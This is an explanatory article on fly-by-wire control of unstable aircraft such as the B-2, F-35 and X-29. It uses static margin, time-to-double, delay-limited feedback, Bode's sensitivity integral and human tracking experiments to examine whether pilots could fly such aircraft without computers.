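# Fly-by-wire flight control and the limits of unaided human control of unstable aircraft

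## Aircraft stability and what fly-by-wire computers do

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go as electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, the hinged or swivelling panels on the wings and tail that turn the aircraft. Older aircraft link the pilot's controls to these surfaces with cables, rods and hydraulic lines. Some fly-by-wire aircraft would fly quite well without help from the computers. Engineers deliberately build others with airframes that diverge from steady flight on their own, so that a small bump in the air grows into a large change of attitude unless something corrects it. The computers make those corrections many times a second. People often cite the F-35 fighter and the B-2 bomber as examples, and say that no human could fly either one without its computers.

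Testing that claim requires knowing how fast the airframe diverges and how fast a person can respond. The rate of divergence depends on aerodynamics, and engineers can estimate it before the aircraft flies.

Unstable and barely stable aircraft are older than computers. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer was "barely stable" and needed constant correction from its pilot, according to Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Aircraft Stability & Control*, and later Wright designs adopted tailplanes as the benefits of stability became clearer. Since then, designers have mostly aimed for aircraft that an average pilot can fly with modest effort. Late in the twentieth century, digital electronics let military designers give up some stability in exchange for less drag and more agility. This approach, called relaxed static stability, gives an aircraft little or no natural stability in pitch and relies on automatic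 control to make it flyable.

### The centre of gravity and the neutral point

An aircraft's weight acts through its centre of gravity. For pitch, the nose-up and nose-down motion, one other point matters as much. This is the neutral point, the place where the extra lift acts when the angle of attack changes, the angle of attack being the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The distance between the two points, as a share of the wing's mean chord (its average width from front to back), is the static margin:

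static margin = (x_np − x_cg) / c̄

Here x measures distance back from the nose and c̄ is the mean chord. The margin is positive when the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point. On a wing with a ten-foot mean chord, a margin of 5% puts the centre of gravity six inches ahead.

When an aircraft in steady flight meets an upward gust, its angle of attack and lift increase. If the static margin is positive, the extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity and tips the nose down, which lowers the angle of attack and returns the aircraft towards its original condition. If the margin is zero, the extra lift acts through the centre of gravity and has no turning effect, so the aircraft stays at its new angle of attack. If the margin is negative, the extra lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity and tips the nose up, which increases the angle of attack and lift further. This continues until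 a control surface opposes the motion or the wing stalls.

An aircraft's static margin can change during flight. Burning fuel shifts the centre of gravity, and an airliner can burn as much as 30% of its take-off weight in flight. The neutral point also moves with speed, shifting back as the flow over the wing becomes supersonic. A larger margin is not always better. Embry-Riddle notes that an aircraft with its centre of gravity too far forward can be so stable that it is hard to manoeuvre.

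### How fast an unstable aircraft diverges

A small disturbance to an unstable aircraft grows exponentially. If it starts at size x₀ and grows at a rate λ per second, its size after t seconds is x₀e^(λt). Setting that equal to 2x₀ and solving for t gives the time to double:

time to double = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

If an unstable aircraft has a growth rate of 0.1 per second, a disturbance takes almost seven seconds to double. At a growth rate of 2 per second, it takes about a third of a second, which makes the aircraft very different for a pilot to fly.

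The static margin alone does not fix this number. Takahashi (2025), in *Design Challenges Faced by Actively Stabilized High-Performance Aircraft*, treats the quick pitching motion of an aircraft as a weight on a spring with a damper, which oscillates at a frequency of roughly

ω ≈ √(−Cmα · q̄ · S · c̄ / Iyy)

where Cmα is the slope of the pitching moment against angle of attack, q̄ the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the speed squared), S the wing area and Iyy the aircraft's inertia in pitch. A positive static margin makes Cmα negative, so the quantity under the root is positive and the aircraft oscillates about its trimmed angle. A negative margin flips the sign. The spring now pushes outwards, and the aircraft diverges at a rate of about √(Cmα · q̄ · S · c̄ / Iyy), which damping lowers somewhat.

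Doubling the speed at a given height quadruples the dynamic pressure and so roughly doubles the growth rate. Doubling an aircraft's length at the same density and shape multiplies its wing area times chord by eight and its inertia by thirty-two, so at the same dynamic pressure it diverges at about half the rate. A bomber with a margin of −8% therefore diverges more slowly than a fighter with the same margin.

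### What designers gain and what they pay

An aircraft with a conventional tail and a comfortable static margin usually needs a downward push from the tail to hold its nose up. The wing must then carry that push as well as the aircraft's weight, which adds drag at both the wing and the tail. Moving the centre of gravity back reduces the push and allows a smaller tail. *Tailless Aircraft Performance Improvements with Relaxed Static Stability* (Ashkenas and Klyde, 1989) cites a series of studies that put the improvement in fuel efficiency at about 4% for ordinary subsonic transports, with larger gains for supersonic cruise.

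Flying wings gain more from instability because they have no tail and must trim with their own trailing edge. On a stable flying wing, the elevons, which are trailing-edge surfaces that control both pitch and roll, have to sit slightly up, which reduces the wing's curvature and its lift. On an unstable one they sit slightly down and add lift. Ashkenas and Klyde estimated the benefit with calculations for two versions of a reconnaissance aircraft, both weighing 194,000 pounds at take-off and based on the geometry of the YB-49, a Northrop jet bomber of the 1940s.

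| Calculated by Ashkenas and Klyde | Stable version | Unstable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static margin | +5% | −8% |
| Highest trimmed lift coefficient | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| Wing area | 4,000 sq ft | 2,800 sq ft |
| Range | baseline | 14% longer |
| Rudder needed after an engine failure at take-off | 53% of travel | 89% of travel |
| Crosswind limit on landing, set by the ailerons | about 27 knots | about 16 knots |
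| Pitch motion on landing, no augmentation | damped oscillation | divergence, doubling in about 0.93 s |

The last entry comes from their growth rate of 0.745 per second, at which a one-degree disturbance would grow to more than nine degrees in three seconds.

The unstable version also responded to the controls sooner. A tailless aircraft raises its nose by swinging its elevons up, which briefly pushes the whole aircraft down before it starts to climb. This delay lasted about one and a half seconds in the stable version and between half and three-quarters of a second in the unstable one. Ashkenas and Klyde considered neither delay bad, but thought the difference could be crucial on larger, heavier tailless aircraft.

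Stealth is the other attraction. Fins and tailplanes reflect radar, so designers of stealthy aircraft have reason to leave them off, but must then find stability elsewhere. Tailless aircraft can still be stable. Virginia Tech's annotated bibliography *Flying Wings/Tailless Aircraft* includes a book on stable designs in the tradition of the Horten brothers, who built flying wings in Germany in the 1930s and 1940s. It also includes a 1987 article in which William Sears, who had worked on Northrop's early flying wings, showed how well the tailless shape and relaxed stability suit each other.

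The lower half of the table shows the disadvantages of the unstable version. Its smaller wing carries smaller control surfaces, and it has less rudder and aileron to spare. Ashkenas and Klyde stopped at −8% because a more unstable aircraft would have lacked the nose-down control power to recover from a stall. No computer can remove that limit, because the control surfaces have to be large enough to overcome the aircraft's instability. The calculated aircraft also used the same mid-span elevons for pitch and roll, with pitch taking priority, which left 15 of a possible 30 degrees of travel for roll.

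### One cycle of the loop

Britt, Volk and colleagues, engineers who worked on the B-2 at Northrop Grumman, describe its flight control system in *Aeroservoelastic Characteristics of the B-2 Bomber and Implications for Future Large Aircraft*. One set of sensors measures the flight condition and the angles at which the air meets the aircraft, and another measures the aircraft's own motion. These readings and the position of the pilot's stick go to the flight control computers, which run in four redundant channels. The computers' commands depend on the readings. In 2008, distorted air data led to an uncommanded pitch-up that destroyed a B-2 on take-off from Guam, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

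The computers then apply the control law, the rules that turn pilot inputs and sensor readings into surface movements. The B-2's pitch law uses load factor (lift divided by weight) and pitch rate. In a law of this type, the stick sets a target, and the computer subtracts the measured value from it to get the error. One part of the command is proportional to the error, and another accumulates it over time, so that even a small persistent error is eventually corrected in full. The strength of the response, or gain, changes with flight condition because a degree of elevon movement has far more effect at high speed than on approach.

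The control law then divides the work among the control surfaces. To soften the effect of a vertical gust, the B-2 pitches quickly into it using its inboard elevons and a small surface on the centreline. That movement tends to make the wing bend, so the outboard elevons move the opposite way to damp the bending.

The command then goes to the actuators, hydraulic devices that move each surface to the position the computers have sent. The aircraft responds, the sensors measure the change, and the next cycle begins. Each stage takes time, and Britt and colleagues had to allow for delays in the sensors, the data bus, the computers and the actuator valves. These delays add up to the effective delay, the total lag between a change in the aircraft and the controller's correction.

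None of this requires the pilot to touch the stick. When the pilot pulls back in an unstable aircraft, the control surfaces must first start the rotation and then move the opposite way to stop it, because the airframe would otherwise keep rotating. The control law makes this reversal, which a pilot with direct command of the surfaces would have to make by hand every time.

### Augmentation, protection, autopilot and reversion

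Talk of "the computer" flying an aircraft runs together several functions that can work or fail separately.

Stability augmentation is automatic feedback that damps or stabilises the aircraft while the pilot flies it. In its simplest form, it supplies damping that the airframe lacks by moving the elevator in proportion to the measured pitch rate. Takahashi points out that this uses up control travel. Surfaces typically move about 30 degrees each way, and he estimates that augmentation can reasonably take a quarter of that, for pitch rates of up to 20 degrees a second. The rest is needed for trim and the pilot's commands. These figures limit the gain to about 0.35 degrees of surface movement for each degree per second of pitch rate.

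Stabilising a divergent airframe can take a much higher gain. Ashkenas and Klyde gave their unstable flying wing a pitch-rate gain of 3.5, ten times Takahashi's ceiling, plus a term for pitch angle. This turned the 0.93-second divergence into a well-damped oscillation. A large aircraft on approach can use such a gain because a gentle pitch rate of 2 degrees a second commands only 7 degrees of elevon. At 20 degrees a second, the same gain would command 70 degrees, more than twice the elevon's maximum deflection.

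Envelope protection is a set of control-law limits that keep the aircraft from stalling, overspeeding or overstressing, whatever the pilot commands. A warning system instead leaves the pilot to act. On the B-2, for example, an alarm sounds as the aircraft nears a Mach number at which it could start to oscillate in pitch, and the pilot has to reduce thrust.

An autopilot takes over part of the pilot's task, such as holding a height, heading or attitude. Britt and colleagues used one in flight tests to hold the B-2's pitch attitude while test equipment shook the control surfaces and the pilot worked only the throttles. Switching off an autopilot leaves the augmentation running, so a pilot who "hand-flies" a B-2 still flies it through the control law. A pilot who relies on the autopilot for years may lose skill that practice can restore, but an airframe with a negative static margin needs its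 augmentation however skilled the pilot is.

Reversion is the switch to a simpler control law when sensors or computers fail. If an aircraft has a comfortably positive static margin, its simplest law can let the stick command the control surfaces directly, and it will still fly like an ordinary aeroplane. A very unstable aircraft is not safe to fly this way, so even its last backup has to include some stabilising feedback.

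### The F-35 and the B-2

The F-35 is a single-seat, single-engine fighter with a fairly conventional layout of a wing, two canted fins and a pair of horizontal tails that swivel as a whole. A US Air Force accident investigation board described its airframe as inherently unstable and in need of artificial stabilisation, so the computers do more than lighten the pilot's workload. The term "inherently unstable" doesn't specify how fast a disturbance grows, and it covers aircraft that double one in five seconds as well as those that double it in a fifth of a second. Research aircraft such as the X-29, with its forward-swept wings, were well towards the fast end.

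The B-2 has no fins or tailplanes. Three sets of elevons control pitch and roll, and a surface on the centreline helps control pitch. Split panels on the outer wing control yaw, the side-to-side swing of the nose, by opening above and below to create drag that pulls one side back.

Britt and colleagues describe the aircraft as having "near-neutral pitch stability" and as statically unstable in certain conditions. They give its inherent instability as one reason it needs fast actuators. In flight it was more stable than wind-tunnel tests had predicted, and they had to adjust both their models and the feedback gains.

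The B-2 needs its augmentation full time, so engineers could not test it with the augmentation off. Instead, they moved each control surface in known random patterns, recorded how the augmented aircraft responded, and used those recordings to calculate how the bare airframe would respond. They could do this because they knew the control law exactly, which left the bare airframe's response as the only unknown.

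As the aircraft neared the top of its speed range, shock waves formed on the wing and moved the centre of lift back by as much as three feet. This made the aircraft more stable, and its quicker pitching motion began to interact with the bending of the wing. Just beyond the operational limit, the crew encountered a small, persistent pitch oscillation that neither analysis nor wind-tunnel tests had predicted.

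Britt and colleagues offer less evidence on yaw, so most of it comes from related aircraft. Joosten writes in *Piloted Assessment of the Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities of the Flying-V*, a study of a tailless airliner concept at Delft, that flying wings are known for their limited stability in roll and yaw. They have little or no fin to swing the nose back into the wind. Drag rudders can substitute for a fin, but they need powerful actuators and give too little control at high angles of attack, according to *Tailless Technologies Benefit Compared to 1995 SOA*, an engineering briefing. The YB-49 had small fins and, according to a history from Edwards AFB, control problems in both pitch and yaw. Test pilots still flew it in the 1940s, long before digital flight control.

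None of this is a measurement of what a human could do with a B-2. The ban on testing without augmentation is good evidence that its engineers thought the risk unacceptable, but it also means that their flight tests never tested the popular claim. "Near-neutral" puts the B-2 close to the boundary between stable and unstable, on one side or the other depending on speed and loading. The time to double can be long for such an aircraft, so the term doesn't suggest immediate loss of control. Ashkenas and Klyde's figures imply a time to double of 0.93 seconds, but for a different aircraft, with a static margin chosen for the study.

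The claim that a pilot cannot fly a fly-by-wire aircraft without its computers is true in one sense. If the only path from the stick to the control surfaces runs through the computers, a pilot who loses all of them has no controls, even if the airframe is stable. It is harder to say whether a pilot who could still command the surfaces, but had no automatic feedback, could keep the aircraft pointing the right way. That depends on the time to double, which is how long a disturbance takes to double in size, and on the delay between the pilot seeing or feeling a change and correcting it by hand.

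## What control theory says about delay and instability

Corrections to an unstable aircraft always arrive late. The controller, whether a pilot or a computer, works from what the aircraft was doing one effective delay ago, and the disturbance keeps growing in the meantime. Over a delay of T seconds it grows by a factor of

e^(pT)

where p is the growth rate that appeared earlier as λ. Control engineers usually write p, for "pole", their name for the numbers that describe a system's natural motions.

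On an aircraft with p = 6 per second, a disturbance doubles in about 0.12 seconds. If the pilot has an effective delay of 0.2 seconds (a round figure, since measured human delays vary with the task), a one-degree error grows to about 3.3 degrees before the pilot's first correction has any effect. A computer with a delay of 0.02 seconds starts correcting the same error at about 1.13 degrees.

On a less unstable aircraft, where a disturbance doubles in one second (p ≈ 0.69), a one-degree error grows to only 1.15 degrees during the pilot's 0.2-second delay. The pilot of this aircraft and the computer on the more unstable one have almost equally hard jobs, because the difficulty depends on the product of the growth rate p and the delay T.

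### The limit on proportional feedback

The simplest controller uses proportional feedback, which means that it pushes back in proportion to the error it last measured. For a first-order system, one with a single growth rate, the error x then follows

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The first term is the airframe's divergence, and the second is the delayed correction, with gain k. If k is not larger than p, the correction is too weak to stop even a slowly growing error.

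Without a delay, any gain above p would work. With one, too much gain is also a problem, because a strong correction keeps pushing after the error has gone and drives the aircraft the other way. At the gain where this overshooting just fails to die out, x swings steadily at some frequency ω. Putting a steady swing into the equation gives two conditions:

k·cos(ωT) = p  and  k·sin(ωT) = ω

Dividing the sine condition by the cosine condition gives tan(ωT) = ω/p, or

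tan(ωT) / (ωT) = 1 / (pT)

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is always more than 1. The equation therefore has a solution only if pT is less than 1. As pT rises towards 1, ωT shrinks to zero and the upper limit on the gain, p/cos(ωT), falls towards the lower limit, p, so no workable gain remains at pT = 1.

Proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the system only if pT < 1, which means the time to double must be longer than about 0.69 times the delay. With a 0.2-second delay, it must be longer than about 0.14 seconds.

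For the pilot of the violent aircraft, pT is 1.2, so no gain can stabilize the aircraft. For the computer flying the same aircraft, pT is 0.12, and any gain between 6 and about 75 per second works. The pilot of the gentle aircraft can use any gain between 0.69 and about 7.4 per second.

This doesn't quite rule out a pilot controlling the violently unstable aircraft, because people can do more than respond in proportion to the error. A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing can, in theory, stabilise a first-order system up to pT = 2. One that remembers its recent commands can go further by calculating where the aircraft will be when its next command takes effect. With a perfect model of the aircraft, it could cope with any delay. There is also a precise limit on how inaccurate the model can be.

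### A bound that covers every linear controller

A linear controller's response doubles when its input doubles. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) prove a limit that applies to all linear controllers, no matter how accurately they predict.

The closed-loop response, H, is the number of degrees the aircraft's pitch wobbles when the controller's reading of pitch wobbles by one degree at a given frequency. For an unstable system with growth rate p and delay T, the peak of H across all frequencies is at least e^(pT).

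A complex number s can describe a signal, with an imaginary s representing a steady oscillation and a positive real s representing exponential growth. The closed-loop response H equals L/(1 + L), where L is the combined effect of the aircraft, the controller and the delay around the loop. When s equals p, the airframe's own growth rate, the aircraft's response is infinite, so L is infinite and H is exactly 1. A delay of T contributes a factor of e^(−pT) to H there, so the rest of H must equal e^(pT).

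If the loop is stable, the maximum modulus principle implies that H without its delay factor is no larger in magnitude at s = p than its peak over all steady oscillations. A delay changes the timing of a steady oscillation but not its size, so H has the same peak, which must therefore be at least e^(pT).

A high peak means that the loop amplifies measurement errors and that a small difference between the aircraft's real response and the expected one can make the loop unstable. At the wrong frequency and with the wrong timing, a difference equal to 1 divided by the peak, as a fraction of the expected response, is enough. For the pilot of the violent aircraft, that fraction is at most 30%.

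| Aircraft and controller | pT | Growth during the delay, and lowest possible peak | Workable proportional gains, per second | Largest mismatch any linear controller could be sure to survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles in 0.12 s, pilot with 0.2 s delay | 1.2 | 3.3 | none | 30% |
| Doubles in 0.12 s, computer with 0.02 s delay | 0.12 | 1.13 | 6 to 75 | 89% |
| Doubles in 1 s, pilot with 0.2 s delay | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.69 to 7.4 | 87% |

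These are best cases. An actual controller may do much worse than the bound, but no linear one can do better.

Leong and Doyle chose stick balancing because readers can try it at home. A short stick falls faster than a long one and is harder to balance, while the stick's weight hardly matters if it is much less than the arm's. They also show that someone who watches a point low on the stick can miss some of its motion, which raises the lowest possible peak. In their formula, looking halfway up the stick's effective length instead of at the top of it multiplies this bound by almost six.

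Aircraft have a similar problem when the pilot controls height. A tailless aircraft sinks briefly before it climbs, so a pilot who watched only the altimeter would at first see height fall after correctly commanding a climb. Pilots can avoid this by watching pitch attitude, and flight control computers avoid it by measuring pitch rate.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Delay, actuator lag, sensor noise and airframe bending all limit a controller. Bode's sensitivity integral, which grew out of work on amplifiers in the 1940s, gives a way to measure their combined effect.

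The sensitivity S compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without feedback, at each frequency. Where S is below 1, feedback reduces the effect of disturbances, and where S is above 1, feedback makes it worse. For an unstable system, provided that the loop weakens quickly enough at high frequencies, Bode's result is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π · (sum of the unstable growth rates)

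The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable system the right side is zero, so the reduction and amplification balance exactly. In an unstable system the amplification exceeds the reduction by an amount that grows with p. Changing the control law can move the amplification from one frequency to another but cannot reduce the net total.

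Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked at Honeywell, called this quantity "dirt" in *Respect the Unstable*, the published version of a 1989 lecture. He compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

Stein pointed out that no physical system behaves predictably over an infinite range of frequencies, so a designer can't make the dirt harmless by spreading it thinly over such a range, as would be possible on paper. He called the range in which the hardware follows its commands faithfully the available bandwidth. All the dirt has to fit inside it, so a narrower bandwidth means a higher pile.

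### Stein's calculation for the X-29

Grumman's designers wanted the X-29 to be modestly unstable at supersonic speed. Because the neutral point shifts with speed, this made the aircraft much more unstable at subsonic speed. Stein gives a growth rate of up to 6 per second, which is the figure used in the worked example.

He then went through the hardware for its available bandwidth, in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 of these):

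- sensors: 120 or more
- airflow around the control surfaces: about 100
- actuators: about 70, for small movements
- bending of the fuselage: about 40
- computers, which sampled 80 times a second: 30 to 40

He took 40 as the limit. He also wanted feedback to perform well up to a frequency Ω₁ of 3 radians per second. He assumed that sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays flat up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and then returns to 1. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives the lowest possible peak:

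peak = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = e^((18.8 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Stein reads it as about 1.75. He then calculated a realistic loop of this shape and found that its largest phase margin was 35 degrees. The phase margin is how much more lag, measured as an angle, a feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The usual military requirement was 45 degrees. Several design teams had argued for years over why nobody could meet this requirement, and Stein thought this short calculation would have settled the matter at the start. The X-29 flew under a special exemption, and flight measurements of its loop came close to his calculated one.

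In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) reexamined Stein's analysis at NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the available bandwidth of 40 radians per second but not Stein's reasons for it. The fuselage started to bend at about 70 radians per second, not 40, and the computers sampled fast enough not to be the limit. The main limit was an actuator lag at about 20 radians per second, which the control law partly offset. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the control law as well as the hardware, so it is harder to know in advance.

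In Grauer's models, the X-29's growth rate and phase margin also varied with flight condition. On approach, at about Mach 0.25, the growth rate was about 1.5 per second and the phase margin 49 degrees, so a disturbance doubled in 0.46 seconds. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, the growth rate was 5.1 per second and the phase margin 35 degrees, so a disturbance doubled in 0.14 seconds.

Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, a NASA aircraft designed for a quieter sonic boom. Its fastest instability grows at about 3.1 per second, half the X-29's rate, but its airframe also starts to bend at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Stein's formula, with a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, predicted more robustness for the X-59 than the detailed models did. Those models still showed acceptable gain and phase margins, because a high sensitivity peak lowers the guaranteed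 margins but not always the actual ones. He concluded that the method is useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for design.

For the same reason, Stein's numbers for people are best treated as rough. He estimated a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If sensitivity is flat across that range, its lowest possible peak is e^(πp/Ωₐ), where p is the instability's growth rate and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. At the X-29's growth rate of 6, that peak is between 3.5 and 6.6 for a person and 1.6 for a computer with a bandwidth of 40. Stein compared flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick with all its weight at the tip, and did not expect a pilot to manage it for long without automatic help. A uniform stick of about 16 inches falls at the same rate.

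His rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The X-29's ratio is less than seven. Applied to people, the rule limits the growth rate to between 1 and 1.5 per second, which means a deviation must take at least about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds to double. The rule is meant to leave a comfortable margin, though, and a pilot might be able to control a more unstable aircraft for a while.

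### The crossover model of the pilot

Modeling a pilot as a fixed delay and a bandwidth leaves out the pilot's most useful trait, the ability to adapt. For *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965), McRuer, Graham and colleagues ran experiments to test and extend a mathematical model of the pilot, varying both the simulated vehicle and the motion it had to follow. In a typical compensatory task, a person watches a display that shows only the error and moves a stick to reduce it.

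The pattern that came out of this line of work is McRuer's crossover model. People change their own behaviour to suit the vehicle, so that the pilot and the vehicle together behave in much the same way each time. Near the crossover frequency ω_c, above which the pilot's corrections become too weak to do much, the combination is roughly

pilot × vehicle ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

where τ is the pilot's effective delay and j is the square root of −1. If the stick commands a steady rate of turn, the pilot responds in proportion to the error. If the stick commands an acceleration, the pilot has to respond to the error's rate of change as well, which engineers call supplying lead. If the vehicle simply follows the stick, the pilot smooths the error out.

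For these stable or neutral vehicles, the phase margin is 90 degrees minus the lag from the delay, and the pilot can always get more of it by responding less strongly. That option disappears when the vehicle diverges. For a first-order divergence, the model becomes

pilot × vehicle ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω − p)

which is the same loop as proportional feedback with a delay. The pilot must now respond with a strength of at least p. With a stable aircraft, a pilot who has started an oscillation can often stop it by easing off the stick, but here easing off too far lets the aircraft diverge.

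The equations above then show how the pilot's room shrinks as the aircraft becomes less stable. For a delay of 0.2 seconds:

| Growth rate, per second | Time to double | Strongest workable response, as a multiple of the weakest | Best phase margin | Extra delay that would use up the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.69 | 1 s | 10.7 | 48° | 0.49 s |
| 1.5 (about the X-29 on approach) | 0.46 s | 4.6 | 31° | 0.23 s |
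| 2.5 | 0.28 s | 2.5 | 16° | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 0.17 s | 1.4 | 4° | 0.03 s |
| 5 or more | 0.14 s or less | none | none | none |

In the model, the aircraft does not become unflyable until the last row, but small lapses become dangerous well before that. At a growth rate of 2.5, a pilot who is a tenth of a second slower than usual has almost no stability margin left. For the pilot to keep the 45-degree margin that military designers ask of a computer, the aircraft would need a time to double of about 0.85 seconds, somewhat longer than Stein's rule suggests.

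Real aircraft are usually a little harder to control than the table indicates. An unstable aircraft normally has a decaying pitch motion as well as the growing one, and the pilot has to supply lead to cancel the lag from the decaying motion. In tracking experiments, supplying lead lengthened the pilot's delay, although a mild divergence on its own shortened it. If lead raised the delay from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at a growth rate of 2.5 per second, the strongest workable response would fall from 2.5 times the weakest to 1.5 times.

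### What the models leave out

The e^(pT) bound covers any linear controller that predicts from what it has measured, but not one with advance knowledge. A pilot who is about to raise the nose knows this before the instruments show it, and can start the opposite movement in time to stop the rotation. This helps with planned manoeuvres but not with an unseen gust, whose effect will still have grown by a factor of e^(pT) before anyone can respond.

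Pilots also don't correct continuously. They may ignore small errors, or make a correction and wait to see its result. This behaviour isn't linear, so neither the bound nor the crossover model strictly applies to it, but errors still grow while the pilot waits. Suppose a pilot checks the pitch attitude every half-second and has a 0.2-second delay. A one-degree error that begins just after a check can reach 1.6 degrees on the gentle aircraft before any correction. On the violent one, the same formula gives 67 degrees, far beyond the point where the aircraft would have stalled.

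The equations so far also assume that the control surfaces can supply whatever correction the controller commands. Myers, McRuer and Johnston (1984), in *Flying Qualities and Control System Characteristics for Superaugmented Aircraft*, note that an unstable aircraft starts to diverge again whenever a surface reaches its limit. They expected this to be brief usually, because the pilot would ease off or the gust would reverse.

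A shorter delay lets a controller recover from larger errors. If the largest possible correction is U and the error grows at rate p, full control can only hold an error smaller than U/p. The error grows during the delay T, so the largest initial error the controller can recover from is (U/p)·e^(−pT). Suppose that full control on the violent aircraft can just hold a 10-degree error. The computer can then recover from an initial error of up to 8.9 degrees, while a pilot, however skilled, can recover from no more than 3 degrees.

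Rate limiting, in which a control surface cannot move as fast as the controller commands, has a similar effect. A surface that moves at up to 60 degrees a second can follow an oscillation with an amplitude of 6 degrees at 10 radians per second, but only 3 degrees at 20. The controller therefore has less bandwidth for large corrections than for small ones. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller with rate limits, small commands produced a stable response that overshot by about 100%. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum rate, and commands only slightly larger than those sent the aircraft out of control.

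Learning matters most when the augmentation fails in flight. The crossover model describes a practised person in steady conditions, but this pilot has practised on the augmented aircraft, which responds quite differently to the stick. The pilot has to learn a new way of flying while the error grows. If the error doubles every second, it grows from one degree to eight in three seconds. At a growth rate of 2.5 per second, this takes 0.83 seconds, about four times the pilot's delay.

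## Laboratory experiments on human reaction and motion sensing

The limits calculated above assume that the pilot's delay is roughly 0.2 seconds and that the pilot can perceive the error that needs correcting. Laboratory experiments have tested both assumptions. Delay matters most in an aircraft that diverges within about a second. When the divergence takes tens of seconds, any pilot has time to respond, and the main difficulty is noticing the change.

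### Reaction time and effective delay

In a test of simple reaction time, a person presses a button when a light comes on. A young adult takes about 0.2 seconds to respond. With several lights and a button for each, the person also has to choose which button to press, and the time grows with the number of choices, often to 0.4 seconds or more.

A pilot keeping an unstable aircraft level is already watching the attitude and moving the stick, and no single moment marks the start of a disturbance, so experimenters estimate the effective delay from continuous tracking. They add an unpredictable disturbance to a display, record how the person moves the stick, and compare the two signals frequency by frequency. A pure delay produces a phase lag that grows in proportion to frequency, so the slope of the lag plotted against frequency gives the delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stick runs 11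 degrees behind the error at 1 radian per second and 57 degrees behind at 5 radians per second.

Seeing, deciding and moving all add to a person's reaction delay. Seeing takes up to about a tenth of a second because the retina and the visual parts of the brain are slow. Deciding on the direction and size of a correction takes a long time when the task is new, but very little once the person is used to it. Moving takes roughly another tenth of a second, mostly because muscles need time to build up force. The total delay in tracking tasks is usually between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds, and longer if the person has to supply lead.

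Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for stick balancing, which requires lead, and regard 0.2 seconds as unrealistically fast. Increasing the delay from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds raises the shortest time to double that proportional feedback can stabilize from about 0.14 seconds to about 0.21.

A quick test shows that vision is the slow part of the eye's response to motion. A hand shaken in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same speed. The same eye muscles work in both cases, but when the head moves, the inner ear drives them through the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the head's motion with a delay of only about a hundredth of a second. A pilot in a moving cockpit can therefore feel a sudden rotation before seeing it, unlike a person at a desk.

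These figures all come from people who expected the stimulus, whether a light in a reaction-time test or a disturbance in a tracking test. A pilot whose augmentation fails without warning can take seconds to notice the failure and work out what it means before making any useful correction.

### The critical tracking task

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, turned the stability limit into a test of the person. The subject watches a marker on a screen and uses a small stick to keep it in the centre. A computer makes the marker unstable according to

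dx/dt = p·(x − u)

where x is the marker's distance from the centre, u is the position of the stick and p is the growth rate. This is the first-order divergence that the delay limit describes. The experimenters don't need to add a disturbance, because small errors in the subject's own movements are enough to set the marker off.

The computer then raises p, quickly at first and more slowly once the subject begins to struggle, until the marker runs off the screen. The value of p at that moment is the subject's critical instability.

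Practised people typically lose control when the instability's growth rate reaches about 4 to 7 per second, or a doubling time of 0.17 to 0.10 seconds. Proportional feedback fails when the growth rate multiplied by the delay reaches 1, so someone who loses control at 5 per second has an effective delay of a little under 0.2 seconds. In later tests on trained crews, the growth rate at which they lost control correlated well with the delays and crossover frequencies measured in longer tracking tests.

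These results are good support for the crossover model under the conditions that test it most severely. The model predicts that a person can no longer control a first-order divergence when its growth rate is close to 1/T, and people do lose control near that rate. For the X-29 research aircraft, Stein's worst-case growth rate of 6 per second and the 5.1 per second that Grauer later calculated for one flight condition fall in the range where practised people lose control in the on-screen task. The aircraft's growth rate on approach, 1.5 per second, is well below that range.

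However, the task overstates how well a person could control an unstable aircraft. The marker can be controlled without lead, which an aircraft's pitching motion usually requires and which lengthens the pilot's delay. The score is also the growth rate at which the person loses control. Nobody can work for long just below that rate, because the range of responses that keep the marker on the screen is almost zero. A more realistic limit for several minutes of flying would be a good deal lower.

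### Balancing a stick

Balancing a stick on the palm is closer to controlling an aircraft because moving the hand changes the tilt only indirectly. The person therefore has to respond to both the tilt and how fast it is changing.

If the stick is much lighter than the arm, its tilt grows at a rate of about p = √(g/l), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the effective length (two-thirds of the actual length for a uniform stick). Shorter sticks therefore fall faster. The last two columns below give the e^(pT) bound on the closed-loop peak.

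| Stick length | Growth rate, per second | Time to double | Lowest peak, 0.2 s delay | Lowest peak, 0.3 s delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m | 3.1 | 0.22 s | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 3.8 | 0.18 s | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 m | 5.4 | 0.13 s | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 m | 7.7 | 0.09 s | 4.6 | 10 |

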